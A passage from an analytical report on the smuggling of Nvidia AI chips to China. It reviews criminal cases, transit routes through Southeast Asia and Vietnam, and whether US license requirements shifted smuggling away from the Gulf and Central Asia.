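| Singapore, three people charged in February 2025 | Servers worth $390 million | Singapore | No |
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s; $3.89 million in payments | Malaysia and Thailand | No |
| Houston | $160 million in chips, including attempted exports | Not given | Unknown |
| Supermicro servers, March 2026, widened in December | $2.5 billion in sales, of which at least $510 million reached China | Southeast Asia, country not given | Unknown |
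| California, October 2026 | Servers worth $300 million | Malaysia | No |
| Taiwan, nine people indicted in August 2026 | 74 of 130 servers | Not given | Unknown |

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, puts the total for the four American cases at about $974 million. Of that, $304 million, or 31 percent, went through Malaysia or Thailand, where sellers did not need a license based on the destination country. The remaining $670 million is identified only as going through Southeast Asia, which includes countries the rule covered (Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia) and countries it did not (Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia).

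On these figures alone, the share that passed through covered countries could be from zero to 69 percent, but the lower part of that range is more likely. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* reported in 2025 that smugglers typically used third countries outside the American restrictions, often moving the goods through several places to hide their origin.

*Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which, according to prosecutors, the paperwork for shipments marked for Malaysia or Singapore looked valid when the goods left the United States because neither destination required a license at the time. A smuggler who named Dubai as the destination would have needed a license, and so would also have had to deceive US licensing officers.

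In the largest case, prosecutors accuse a cofounder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and others of selling servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed most of them on to China. The cofounder has pleaded not guilty, another defendant pleaded guilty in November 2026, and a third remains at large. Supermicro is not a defendant. Prosecutors also allege that inspectors saw non-working replicas after the real servers had gone, which suggests that site visits alone may not detect diversion in the Gulf.

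On December 8, 2026, the Justice Department added a Chinese businessman to the case and said the defendants had obtained servers for the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed and its customers. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reported that the businessman allegedly used his own companies to conceal who the orders were for. The indictment appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially tied Megaspeed to smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

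Megaspeed had already drawn attention because it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia's inspections of its data centers found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or some may have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Tom's Hardware reported that Singapore's government had confirmed it was investigating possible export control violations.

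The Supermicro servers and Megaspeed's missing processors make up about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations, or 89 percent. Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate, which seemed reasonable in April 2026, but prosecutors now say that some of the Supermicro servers were bought for Megaspeed. If so, the list may count a few of the same chips twice. A single case of similar size in the Gulf would greatly change the list's geographical distribution.

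### Leaks through Vietnam

Restricted chips reached China through at least one country that the rule covered. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went to Hong Kong or mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Of those three countries, the rule covered only Vietnam.

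All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, identified six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060 bound for two Chinese companies. Two of the shipments, containing 24 A100s in total, left Vietnam for Hong Kong in July and October 2024, well after the license requirement took effect in November 2023. Adding Vietnam to the list therefore did not close it as a route. The chips may have entered Vietnam before the requirement took effect, however, so the shipments don't prove that a smuggler got around the licensing system.

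The sums are very small compared with those in the criminal cases. $13.4 million would buy 536 H100s at $25,000 each, well under 1 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025. Trade records mainly cover shipments that smugglers declare, so they are better evidence that a route exists than of how much is shipped along it.

### Why so few cases involve the Gulf or Central Asia

No case in the table has a known route through a Gulf or Central Asian country. The requirement may have deterred smugglers, they may have moved to other countries, or there may have been little smuggling through either region in the first place.

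The lack of recorded cases involving the Gulf is limited evidence that no chips were diverted through it. C4ADS used Southeast Asian trade data to trace shipments, so it was unlikely to find a route through Dubai. American prosecutors mostly bring cases that start with a seller in the United States, so they might never learn of a Gulf trader who bought from a distributor elsewhere. The table is also not a complete list of cases worldwide.

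If each large smuggling operation has a one in four chance of coming to light, in line with Epoch AI's central assumption, the chance that four operations in the Gulf would all have stayed hidden is about 32 percent (0.75⁴). For ten operations, it is about 6 percent. The record is therefore fairly good evidence against a large Gulf smuggling trade but poor evidence against a small one.

There is little sign that the requirement reduced smuggling overall or made chips harder to get in China. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling rise after 2023, and CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips cost less to rent in China than in the United States. This evidence is inconclusive, because smuggling might have grown even faster without the requirement, and weak demand or chips bought before the controls could also explain the low rents.

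The license requirement probably deterred some resellers. A trader in Sharjah who wanted to resell H100s now needed a supplier willing to apply for a license in his name. Deterring such traders would reduce smuggling through the UAE, but it would not reduce China's supply if a trader in Kuala Lumpur took the same orders.

Displacement, strictly defined, requires that chips were reaching China through the Gulf or Central Asia before November 2023, and that this flow shrank afterward while traffic through other places grew. Traffic elsewhere did grow. According to The Economist, Taiwan, where Nvidia's main supplier makes its chips, exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, including nearly $2 billion in March. The quarterly total was almost as much as in all of 2024.

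But that surge came more than a year after the 2023 rule and only months before companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, so buyers had good reason to import early. Malaysia was also quickly building data centers, some of them for Chinese customers who could rent the chips legally, so most of the extra processors may have stayed in the country.

The claim that the rule displaced smuggling from the Gulf assumes that chips were already reaching China through the region. That assumption lacks evidence, since the public case for covering the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023 included no documented shipments of AI chips to China. According to Epoch AI, CNAS judged chip smuggling of every kind to be fairly small in late 2023, though it expected smuggling to grow, so there may have been little in the Gulf to displace.

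That leaves the third explanation, which predicts few cases of diversion through these regions, both before and after the rule, and many through places with stronger links to Chinese buyers. The record broadly fits this. A lawyer who advised firms in Southeast Asia told The Economist that Chinese companies could get restricted chips fairly easily by setting up local subsidiaries. Malaysia and Singapore would probably have attracted smugglers even if exports to the UAE had needed no license.

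For Central Asia, the clearly best explanation is that little was being diverted through the region to begin with, since a broker had no obvious reason to send an expensive server through Almaty when Singapore was available. The Gulf is harder to judge because it has busy ports and business ties to China. Smuggling there might well have grown along with the worldwide trade after 2023 if sellers had been free to ship.

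The requirement may have steered new smuggling away from the Gulf, though it probably displaced little existing smuggling. The cases fit this reading, since prosecutors have named only transit countries where the first sale needed no country-based license. Vietnam is the main evidence against giving the requirement too much credit, because some chips went through it even though it was on the same list as the UAE and Kazakhstan.

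The rule of November 2026 offers a better test of whether license requirements change smugglers' routes, because it added them for countries where investigators had already found smuggling. If they do, smugglers should now move from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to countries still off the list, such as India, where C4ADS has found shipments. If proximity and business ties to China matter more, Malaysia should remain a leading route. Court records will take time to show the result, since prosecutors brought the Florida case ten months after the shipments ended in January 2025.
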